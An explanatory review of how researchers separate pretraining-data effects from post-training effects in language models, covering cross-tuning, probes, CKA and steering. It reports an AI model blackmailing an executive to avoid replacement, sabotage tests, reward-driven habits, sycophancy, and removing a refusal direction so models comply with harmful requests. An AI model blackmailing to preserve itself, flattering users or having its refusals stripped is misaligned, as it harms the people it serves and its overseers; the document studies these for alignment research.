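# Separating the effects of pretraining data from those of post-training inside closed frontier language models

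## What is being separated, and what stands in the way?

Developers build a large language model in stages. During pretraining, they fit a neural network to predict text from a very large corpus, and during post-training, they turn the resulting base model into an assistant or agent. When the finished model shows some trait, such as a bias or an odd turn of phrase, the trait may come from the pretraining text, from the examples and rewards used in post-training, or from both. Telling these sources apart requires comparing the model before and after post-training. Outsiders cannot make that comparison directly for the most capable commercial models, which run as closed services.

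People disagree about the answer for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which the model works as an email assistant named Alex at a fictional company. The emails reveal that the company is about to replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Anthropic had already raised this worry in a piece on how models take on characters,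 where it named HAL 9000 and the Terminator as baggage that comes with being an AI.

*Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the diagnosis. "Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. In the comments, the essay's author suggests two other explanations that fit the same data. The model may have absorbed many stories of humans blackmailing humans, and the scenario's many planted clues may have led it to produce another. Or reinforcement learning during post-training may have given the model a weak drive towards power, and it may have treated blackmail as a way to gain power. The author does not insist on either explanation, and accepts that some current misbehaviour is probably role-play learned in pretraining.

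The research behind the X post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more careful than the post. The researchers began with three hypotheses: Anthropic's training on good behaviour had accidentally rewarded the wrong thing; some other part of post-training, such as training for capabilities, had generalised badly; or safety training had left gaps, where the model fell back on its "pretraining prior", the expectations it had formed from the corpus about how such a text continues. They favour the third. Nearly all of the safety data for Claude 4 was ordinary chat, without the software tools that an agent uses. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had attached mainly to the Claude character. And a base model trained on 14 million tokens of invented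 stories about well-behaved AIs, then given generic chat training, misbehaved less than a model that was not trained on the stories.

This evidence makes a pretraining contribution believable but does less to rule out rival explanations. The team's reinforcement learning on a smaller, Haiku-class model used environments aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether capability training caused the misbehavior in Claude 4. A successful remedy doesn't identify a cause either. Documents and stories in the style of pretraining cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, but a small set of chats in which the assistant advises a user on an ethical dilemma also worked, cutting Sonnet 4's average over three such tests from 22% to low single digits. Inferring the cause from the remedy would implicate pretraining in the first case and post-training in the second. The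 news site Silicon Canals (2026) had to correct an article in October for presenting science fiction as the proven cause.

In one case, the developer did find the source of a habit. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward scored answers with a goblin or gremlin higher than answers to the same problem without one. Mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had spread beyond the condition in which OpenAI rewarded it. The investigators could see the reward, the training samples and the change over the course of training, none of which people outside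 the company had.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is the broadest stage. The developer cuts the corpus into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's weights to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus. Predicting tokens well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world and about people. In an example from Anthropic, an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model that represents anger will predict the message better.

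Many developers then add mid-training, a stage that uses a smaller, more selective mix of data, often including worked reasoning or instructions. Some of the "base models" that companies release have already been through mid-training.

Post-training follows pretraining and has several parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations. In preference optimisation, developers shift the model towards whichever of two answers a human or an automated judge prefers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used for most of Claude 4's safety training, combines the last two by using human preferences to build the grader.

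The stages are less distinct than this order suggests. Kutasov and colleagues' invented stories are formatted like pretraining text, but the model was trained on them after pretraining had ended. Traits can also pass from one model's post-training into the next model's training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, and its account of how the habit of mentioning them grew includes the reuse of model outputs as training examples. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the sources of synthetic training data for Astra, its current flagship. If any of that text went into Astra's pretraining mix, part of what an investigator would count as a pretraining effect originated in the reward signal used to train an earlier model.

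### Looking inside a model

While a model processes text, it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Each layer in turn computes an update from the token's current vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The numbers in it are activations, which change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

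Most methods in this field assume that a model encodes many properties as directions in the space of activations. In Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, a direction is a list of 2,304 numbers, and the dot product of an activation with the direction measures how strongly the property is present. To find directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had the model write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, ran the stories back through it, and recorded the pattern of activity characteristic of each emotion. As a check, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol. As the dose became dangerous, activity along the "afraid" direction rose and activity along the "calm" direction fell.

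A linear probe uses labeled examples to find a direction in a model's activations. The researcher collects activations for, say, true and false statements and trains a simple classifier σ(w·h + b) to separate them, where h is the activation, w is the direction the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but the model's readout, the computation that turns represented information into an answer, may not use it.

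Sparse autoencoders do without labels. They rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary,

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a direction and nearly all of the strengths a are zero for any given token. Researchers call the entries latents, and then look at the texts on which a latent is strong to work out what it stands for. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, used a two-model relative of this method on Gemma-2 2B and its chat version. One latent had a strength of about 48 on the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and zero when the statement put it in Paris.

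Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations causally affects its behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, h + αd, and observes what the model does. Dumas and colleagues could make the chat model refuse to explain how to make cheese by steering with latents for harmful requests or stereotypes. If steering with a direction changes a behaviour, the direction has some causal effect on it, although a large enough α can push the model into states that no ordinary prompt would produce.

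### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments over where a trait comes from tend to shift between three claims. The weakest is that pretraining produced a representation. Finding the same direction, with the same meaning, in the base checkpoint supports this claim (a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training). Anthropic makes this claim about the emotion vectors in Sonnet 4.5.

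One can also claim that post-training changed when or how the model uses a representation, but this requires comparing the two checkpoints on the same inputs. Anthropic found that post-training Sonnet 4.5 increased the activity of vectors such as "broody" and "reflective" and decreased that of "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of base Gemma-2 2B, a few at a time, with layers from the chat version. When asked who had trained it, the hybrid at first named OpenAI and ChatGPT. It correctly named Google only once the replacement had reached somewhere between layers 20 and 25. The researchers guess that the chat layers supplied the information "this is a chatbot", and that the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot best known from the pretraining corpus.

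The strongest claim is that a behaviour is due to the pretraining data, meaning that it would have been weaker or absent with different pretraining data and the same post-training. Neither of the other claims implies this. For example, an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed in 22% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector, which originated in pretraining, raised the rate, but this does not show that the pretraining data explains the 22%. Later Claude models presumably represent desperation too, and they do not blackmail in Anthropic's tests. The difference must therefore lie elsewhere, perhaps in when the vector becomes active or in what the rest of the network does with it.

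The claim about data also has a broad and a narrow version, and much of the disagreement over Claude 4 is about the difference between them. The broad version is that something in pretraining made blackmail likely, and the narrow version is that stories about evil AIs did. Even if the broad version were proven, the cause could still be stories about humans blackmailing each other.

Some disagreements disappear once the claims are separated. GPT-5.1 surely had a representation of goblins before anyone rewarded it for mentioning them, since the web contains a lot of folklore and fantasy. "It comes from the internet" and "it comes from fine-tuning" are both correct, because the first explains why the model had the representation and the second explains how often it mentioned goblins.

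Knowing which stage caused a behavior helps developers decide which stage to repair. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and the habit came back. The lasting repair was to remove the reward and filter the training data. The origin of a fault doesn't always determine where to repair it, since post-training data could fix a fault in Claude that its developers attribute to pretraining. But a developer who misjudges the origin may patch one scenario and leave the tendency in place. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to the blackmail test, and the model reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

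Researchers outside the companies have a different stake because they work mostly on open models, many of them small, and often on base models. What they learn about a base model's representations should remain a decent guide to the assistant made from it if post-training mostly redirects those representations, but not if it builds new ones.

### What an investigator can get hold of

Which of these claims anyone can test depends on what they have in hand.

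| Access | What it allows | Outsiders' position for closed frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Measuring how often a behaviour occurs, and under which prompts | Available through apps and paid interfaces |
| Token probabilities | Detecting shifts too small to show in a few samples | Partial or absent, depending on the provider |
| Final weights | Reading activations, training probes, steering | None |
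| Base checkpoint | Comparing the same internals before and after post-training | None |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Dating a change to a stage, or to a point within one | None |
| Training data | Finding, removing or adding the texts under suspicion | Broad descriptions only |

OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra through ChatGPT, its programming interface and cloud platforms. Its summary of the training content follows a European Union disclosure form and gives sizes in very wide bands, with more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The only dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI describes the sites its own crawler visited by type, such as patent repositories and "community and general-interest sites", and does not divide the data by training stage. An outsider could not learn from the summary whether a given story was in the corpus,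 let alone whether it was used in pretraining or afterwards.

Anthropic's disclosures are no more helpful for attribution. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were pretrained on "large, diverse datasets" and then underwent "substantial post-training". It describes the proprietary training mix in a few sentences. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, and explains how it treats websites that opt out, which is useful to publishers but of little use for attribution.

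*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Many of the indicators changed between the two editions, which may explain part of the fall. Training data was among the most opaque topics in the new edition. Companies that release model weights don't necessarily disclose their training data, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all release weights, averaged 30 on the index. A researcher who downloads one of their models can probe and steer it, and often compare it with its base version, but cannot look up what it was trained on.

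AI companies can study their own models at earlier stages of training. In a study of automated alignment research, Anthropic used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training, which is nearly what an outside investigator would want. Outsiders sometimes get more access than the public. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluation group, wide-ranging access, initially for eight weeks, including to transcripts and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. But transcripts are still outputs, so they can show in detail what a model did and still leave open which stage of training made it likely.

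Outsiders also can't make up for the missing checkpoints by comparing successive releases. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, someone would have to change one while holding the other fixed, but both changed between these two releases.

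## Which experiment would separate the two effects?

The full experiment crosses pretraining data with post-training. An experimenter trains a model on each of two corpora, puts both base models through each of two post-training procedures, and measures the same property in all four finished models. M(P, Q) denotes that property in a model with pretraining data P and post-training Q. The property can be behavioural, such as the rate of blackmail in a test, or internal, such as how accurately a linear probe decodes toxicity. Architecture, model size and the amount of training have to stay the same, or their effects get mixed up with those of P.

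Q has to be a procedure, not just a dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, so two different base models given the same rewards will train on different text. That difference counts towards the result because it is one of the ways pretraining affects the finished model.

Here is an example with invented numbers. M is the share of conversations in which a model flatters the user, A and B are two corpora, and X and Y are two post-training procedures.

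| Invented values of M | Post-training X | Post-training Y |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Corpus B | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Using corpus A instead of B raises flattery by 0.30 under X and by 0.50 under Y. The main effect of pretraining is the average of these, 0.40. Using X instead of Y raises flattery by 0.10 with corpus A and by 0.30 with corpus B, so the main effect of post-training is 0.20. The interaction measures how far the effect of one ingredient depends on the other:

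[M(B,X) − M(B,Y)] − [M(A,X) − M(A,Y)] = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

Subtracting the two pretraining differences, 0.50 − 0.30, gives the same number. (Some statisticians halve it, and its sign depends on the order of subtraction.)

An interaction makes it hard to say how much of a trait is due to each ingredient. Flattery is 0.60 higher in the model made with A and X than in the one made with B and Y. If the corpus is changed first, pretraining adds 0.50 and post-training adds 0.10. If post-training is changed first, each adds 0.30. Both accounts are correct, so whether the increase is "mostly pretraining" depends on the order of the changes.

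An outsider who studies a closed model can measure only M(A,X) = 0.70, which doesn't determine any of these quantities. If M(A,Y) were also 0.70 and both models made from B scored 0.10, pretraining would explain the whole rise. If instead M(B,X) were 0.70 and both models made with Y scored 0.10, post-training would explain all of it. If the other three models all scored 0.10, the rise would require both A and X. Testing the finished model on more prompts can't distinguish these cases, because it only gives a more precise estimate of M(A,X).

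Large interactions also occur in real models. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a clean web corpus with varying amounts of text from the abusive forum 4chan. They scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. Without post-training, the clean model scored 41.4 and a model with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5. After the same preference optimisation, the clean model scored 38.9 and the 4chan model 27.5. The 4chan text therefore raised toxicity by about 8 points in the base model and lowered it by about 11 in the post-trained model. Averaging these two effects gives a main effect close to zero, so anyone who saw only the average would conclude that the 4chan text hardly mattered.

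Li and colleagues think that the extra examples gave the model a clearer representation of toxicity, which post-training could then suppress. In support of this, their probes decoded toxicity somewhat more accurately from a model trained with 25% 4chan text than from the clean one. Little theory exists to predict when such reversals should happen. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) describes the interaction between the two kinds of data as "poorly understood".

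### What the base checkpoint adds

Suppose the developer of the flattering model also releases the base model trained on corpus A, and this base model flatters in 0.55 of conversations (again an invented number). The difference, 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, is the change that X made, given A. This is a solid causal claim because the finished model started from the base model's exact weights. But it doesn't show how often a base model trained on corpus B would have flattered.

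*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looks in both a base and an instruction-tuned checkpoint for the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that contribute to a model agreeing with a user against the facts. The two checkpoints share seven of the ten strongest heads in the early group and nine of the ten strongest in the late group. The strongest late heads have almost the same effect in both checkpoints, but the strongest early heads have more than twice the effect after instruction tuning (0.116 against 0.051). So most of these heads already contributed to sycophantic agreement before post-training, which then strengthened some of them.

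The comparison shows that the sycophancy appeared before post-training, but not that the pretraining data caused it. A base model also depends on its architecture, its random initial weights, the order of the data and the optimisation method. Some attention heads may form in any transformer trained on human text, whatever the text contains. Showing that the data caused the sycophancy would require a second base model that differs only in its data.

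A trait can also be missing from the base model and still depend on the pretraining data. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models, three of them on data that included different sets of worked reasoning. Adding a small high-quality set to a large and varied one made almost no difference to the base model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model with the addition was 4% ahead, a difference that a comparison of only the base models would have missed.

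### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a two-by-two experiment without pretraining any new models. They took two open base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and tuned each on the same two instruction datasets, a method they call cross-tuning. The datasets were the ones the models' developers had used: Tulu-2 for OLMo, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, and Flan for T5, which covers more than a thousand language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which vary the order of the data and the initial values of the newly added weights, producing twelve models.

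The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice. Thirty came from an existing benchmark with 1,000 test cases per bias. Each case compares a neutral prompt with one designed to trigger the bias. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model plays a manager deciding what share of testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The triggering version adds an earlier question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. They scored the difference between the two answers from −1 to 1, where positive values mean a human-like bias and zero means no bias.

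OLMo and T5 were a useful pair because instruction tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. On a test of whether an argument's believability sways a model's judgement of its validity, the original tuning had moved OLMo's score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. Neither base model showed much of this bias, so if the bias followed the base model after a swap, the base model must already have had a disposition that didn't show in its answers.

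To compare whole patterns of bias, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked whether the points grouped better by base model or by instruction dataset. One of their measures was the silhouette score, the average over all models of

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a model's mean distance to the others in its group and b is its mean distance to the other group. A score of 1 means tight and well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means no grouping. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction dataset 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. An algorithm free to choose any two groups did no better than 0.104. When the researchers replaced the single score per bias with separate scores for 200 scenarios, the base model still came out ahead, 0.066 to 0.034.

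They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The ranking is consistent across their measures, but 0.104 is a low silhouette score. Models with the same base were on average only about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases, so much of the variation is unrelated to either label. Some of it is noise from the random seeds. The three runs of T5 tuned on Flan scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns.

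The appendix lists the scores for every run, so you can also fill in M(P, Q) for one bias at a time. The last three columns below come from arithmetic on the means over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan | Base effect (OLMo − T5) | Instruction effect (Tulu-2 − Flan) | Interaction (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
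| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.31 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Framing and belief bias follow the base model almost perfectly. Loss aversion follows the tuning data instead, and all six models tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher on it than all six tuned on Flan. The claim that biases come from pretraining therefore describes the average of 32 biases and can be wrong about any particular one.

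The design may also favour pretraining, because the team used lighter tuning, which leaves more of the base model in place. To save money, they used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting models recovered at least 85% of the original tuning's gain on a knowledge test, but much less of its effect on some biases. On the framing effect, the official Flan-T5 scores 0.44, while the team's version averages 0.11. The official OLMo scores 0.35, so the fully tuned originals do not have the large gap between the two bases seen in the first row of the table. The loss aversion result needs the same caution, because the official OLMo, tuned on Tulu-2, scores −0.02.

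The base effect also reflects more than data. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as corpus, so P in this grid stands for everything that went into the base model. The team repeated the analysis on six community models built on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and grouping by base again scored higher, 0.096 to 0.014. These bases are closer in design, and the models were fully tuned, which removes the concern about lighter tuning. But six models split three and three allow only ten distinct groupings, so even a perfect result could not reach the usual 5% level of significance.

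These models are small and old by current standards, and the main grid included no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. The study also measured only behaviour, so its results cannot show whether the models represent the biases differently or just act on them differently.

### Why the grid stays empty at the frontier

The cleaner experiment would pretrain one architecture on two corpora. Itzhak and colleagues considered it and called it "costly and unrealistic". For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, using roughly 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours per run, and could not afford to repeat runs with different seeds. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model of the same size trained on 10 trillion tokens, the least that OpenAI's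 disclosure for GPT-6 Astra implies for its text data, would need about eighteen times as much compute, and frontier models are presumably far larger. A developer would have to pretrain a second flagship model that it did not want to sell, then post-train each model twice.

Researchers have therefore run only parts of the grid, or all of it at a small scale. Akter and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, came closest to the full design with capable models. They fine-tuned their four base models on several reasoning datasets and then applied reinforcement learning. The pretraining alone used 512 H100s. The model pretrained without reasoning data never caught up, and it ended 19% behind on the hardest benchmarks. This is good evidence about where reasoning ability comes from, but a disposition such as flattery may not behave the same way.

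Tice and colleagues varied the text about AI in the corpus and kept the post-training fixed, so their experiment is directly relevant to the dispute over Claude's blackmail. The models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. On the main set of questions, a base model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51%. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%.

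All the models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also did better than the ordinary one, although it had done worse before this post-training. Bad examples did cause lasting harm in some variants that received them only late in base training. This is mixed evidence for the claim that stories about evil AIs make a finished model misbehave, and it comes from models too weak to attempt an agentic task like the blackmail test.

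Those late variants also take less compute than repeating all of base training. Tice and colleagues trained an existing base model on one billion more tokens, half of them synthetic documents. When the documents were about well-behaved AIs, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when such documents had been present throughout base training. For some traits, then, an experimenter may only need to redo the end of base training. It is unclear whether such a late addition still counts as pretraining, a problem that applies to mid-trained base models more generally.

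Another design holds the architecture fixed and makes the corpora as different as possible. The developers of talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, also trained a twin on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of compute. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection contains both base models and an instruction-tuned version of the old one. Adding a web twin with the same instruction tuning would allow comparisons between the two corpora both before and after tuning. The corpora would still differ in more than subject matter. *Introducing talkie* reports that the old model does worse on tests of knowledge, and that removing questions that make no sense from a 1930 standpoint only halves the gap. The developers suspect that badly scanned text explains part of the rest.

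An experimenter who suspects particular documents can make a much smaller change. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) go back to an intermediate checkpoint, edit the suspect documents in the next batch of data, and rerun that stretch of training. In one case study they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions, to see whether the model's gender bias changed. The experimenter has to find the right documents by some other method, and also needs the saved optimiser state and the exact order of the data, which few developers publish. If the behaviour changes, the edited text was a cause, but not necessarily the only one. Nadkarni and colleagues found that the documents they had picked out did not fully explain the behaviour.

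Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, spread the cost of pretraining across ten experiments by running them all in a single run, on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. They inserted invented facts, leaked test questions and other planted material, altering 1.8% of the training tokens. Overall performance barely changed, and when they tested for interference between the experiments, they found it was negligible. A frontier developer could afford this because it would add the material to a run it was already paying for. But it would learn only about the texts it planted, and it would have to measure their effects again after post-training.

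## How much of a base model's representation survives post-training?

The weakest claim about a trait's origin is that the base model already had a representation of the trait. Researchers test this by comparing the base model's activations with those of the assistant made from it, mostly in open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Studies seem to disagree about how much post-training changes a model's activations. Some find almost no change, others find large changes, and at least one finds both in the same models on the same inputs. Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures of change.

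### Comparing whole sets of activations

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between a token's activation vectors before and after fine-tuning, averaged over many tokens. The vectors can be compared directly because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the 500th number in one should still correspond to the 500th number in the other.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, doesn't need the coordinates to correspond. The researcher runs a set of tokens through both models and stacks the activations from one layer into two matrices, X for the base model and Y for the post-trained model, with one row per token. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version of the score is

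CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent calculation is easier to picture. XXᵀ is a table of how similar each token's activation is to every other token's, YYᵀ is the same table for the post-trained model, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables.

If post-training rotated every activation in the same way, the tables would not change and CKA would stay at 1, but a probe trained on the base model would point in the wrong direction. CKA can also miss the loss of a whole feature. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 100 and 1, and post-training leaves the first unchanged but replaces the second with an unrelated dimension of equal variance. CKA is then 100² / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999, although one of the layer's two features is gone.

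In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on one task at a time, such as translation or sentiment classification, and computed CKA for every layer. The largest changes came in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA was around 0.7 to 0.9.

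A final-layer CKA of 0.8 between a base model and its assistant would not by itself show that assistant training had done anything unusual. In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) trained Llama-3-8B further on paper abstracts, news and YouTube comments, replacing some words with related ones, such as "coach" with "trainer". They call this post-training, but it was ordinary next-token prediction and didn't produce assistants. Final-layer CKA with the original model averaged between 0.743 and 0.810, depending on which parts of speech they replaced. Control models that saw only the original sentences, repeated to match the amount of training, averaged 0.796. Most of the drop from 1 therefore came from the further training itself rather than the word replacements, even though each run took only about 13 minutes on five GPUs. None of these models went through long reinforcement learning,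 which might change the representations more.

### Trying the base model's directions on the assistant

A more specific test is to find a representation in the base model and check whether it still works in the post-trained one. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for factual knowledge, truthfulness and refusal in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They compared each base model with its developer's finished Instruct version and with a version post-trained only by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the public Tulu dataset.

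The researchers used causal tracing to locate factual knowledge. They had the model label a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". They then reran the false statement, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the activation from the true statement. If the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that activation carried information the model used for its answer. They repeated this for every layer and token to produce a map, which they averaged over up to several hundred pairs of statements.

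The tracing maps barely differ between base and post-trained models. Across seven datasets, two model families and two kinds of post-training, the correlation was above 0.96 in 27 of 28 comparisons. The exception was the Mistral SFT model on negated translations, where it answered "TRUE" to most false statements, so tracing could not locate anything. The correlations are high partly because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero before the comparison, which removes weak contributions. Even so, individual cells sometimes differed by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

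One of the seven datasets consisted of facts extracted from the Tulu fine-tuning data. It was included to check whether facts seen in fine-tuning behave the same way, and they did. But the examples include where the Eiffel Tower is and who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, facts that must have appeared many times in both models' pretraining data. So the test can't show where a model stores a fact that it first learns in post-training.

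The same location can also hold different content in the two models, so Du and colleagues copied activations from one model into the other. Copying from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones that the base model can't use. This asymmetry is useful to anyone applying findings about a base model to its assistant, but a symmetric score such as CKA would not reveal it.

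For truthfulness, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. They built this linear probe from five datasets and tested it on a sixth. On Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, a probe built from the base model scored between 2.3 percentage points worse and 3.8 points better than one built from Instruct itself. On statements about cities, for example, the base probe was right 95.9% of the time and the Instruct probe 94.7%. In Mistral, the base probe scored between 0.2 points worse and 4.7 points better. They dropped the Mistral SFT model from this test because it performed at chance.

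A probe might succeed on information that the model ignores, so they also steered with the direction and measured how far the answers moved towards the opposite verdict, on a scale where 1 means a complete, fully confident reversal. The base direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 on Llama Instruct, and Instruct's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88. Instruct judged "The city of Paris is in China" true with probability 0.94 when they added the base direction, the same as when they added its own.

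This is good evidence that a truthfulness direction survives post-training in these two model families, at least for short statements with an obvious truth value. It doesn't show that the direction influences what the assistant writes in a long answer or whether it flatters a user.

### Refusal is harder to transfer

Du and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in much the same way, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. If the direction controls refusal, removing it from the activations should make the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The table shows refusal rates and includes two additional models, Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B.

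| Post-trained model | Harmful requests, no steering | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests, no steering | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B chat | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |

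In Llama Instruct and Gemma, the base direction has almost no effect on refusal, while the model's own direction eliminates it or nearly does. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The other two rows are less clear. Removing the base direction from Qwen cut refusals from 85% to 13%, which is most of the effect of Qwen's own direction. Adding the base direction to the Llama SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% when the same direction was added to the base model.

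The comparison is also less direct than the one for truthfulness, because the researchers chose the layer and token position at which the direction worked best for each model. In Llama, they used the fourth-last token for the base model, the second-last for SFT and the last for Instruct, so some of the difference between the directions may reflect where they were measured. This can't be the whole explanation, because the positions matched in Gemma and the transfer still failed. The base Llama model also refused only 21% of harmful requests. In such a model, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may mostly encode harmfulness, or the difference in style between the two sets of requests.

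Post-training may not have built refusal from nothing, even if the base model's refusal direction fails to work in the assistant. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding an assistant's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse. If so, the base model could already turn that direction into a refusal but rarely activated it. The Llama results suggest something similar. Meta's Instruct model and the Allen Institute for AI's SFT model share a base but had different post-training data. Yet adding the SFT model's direction to Instruct made it refuse 98% of harmless requests, and removing that direction cut its refusals of harmful ones to 36%. One possible reason is that the shared base influences which direction controls refusal, whoever does the post-training.

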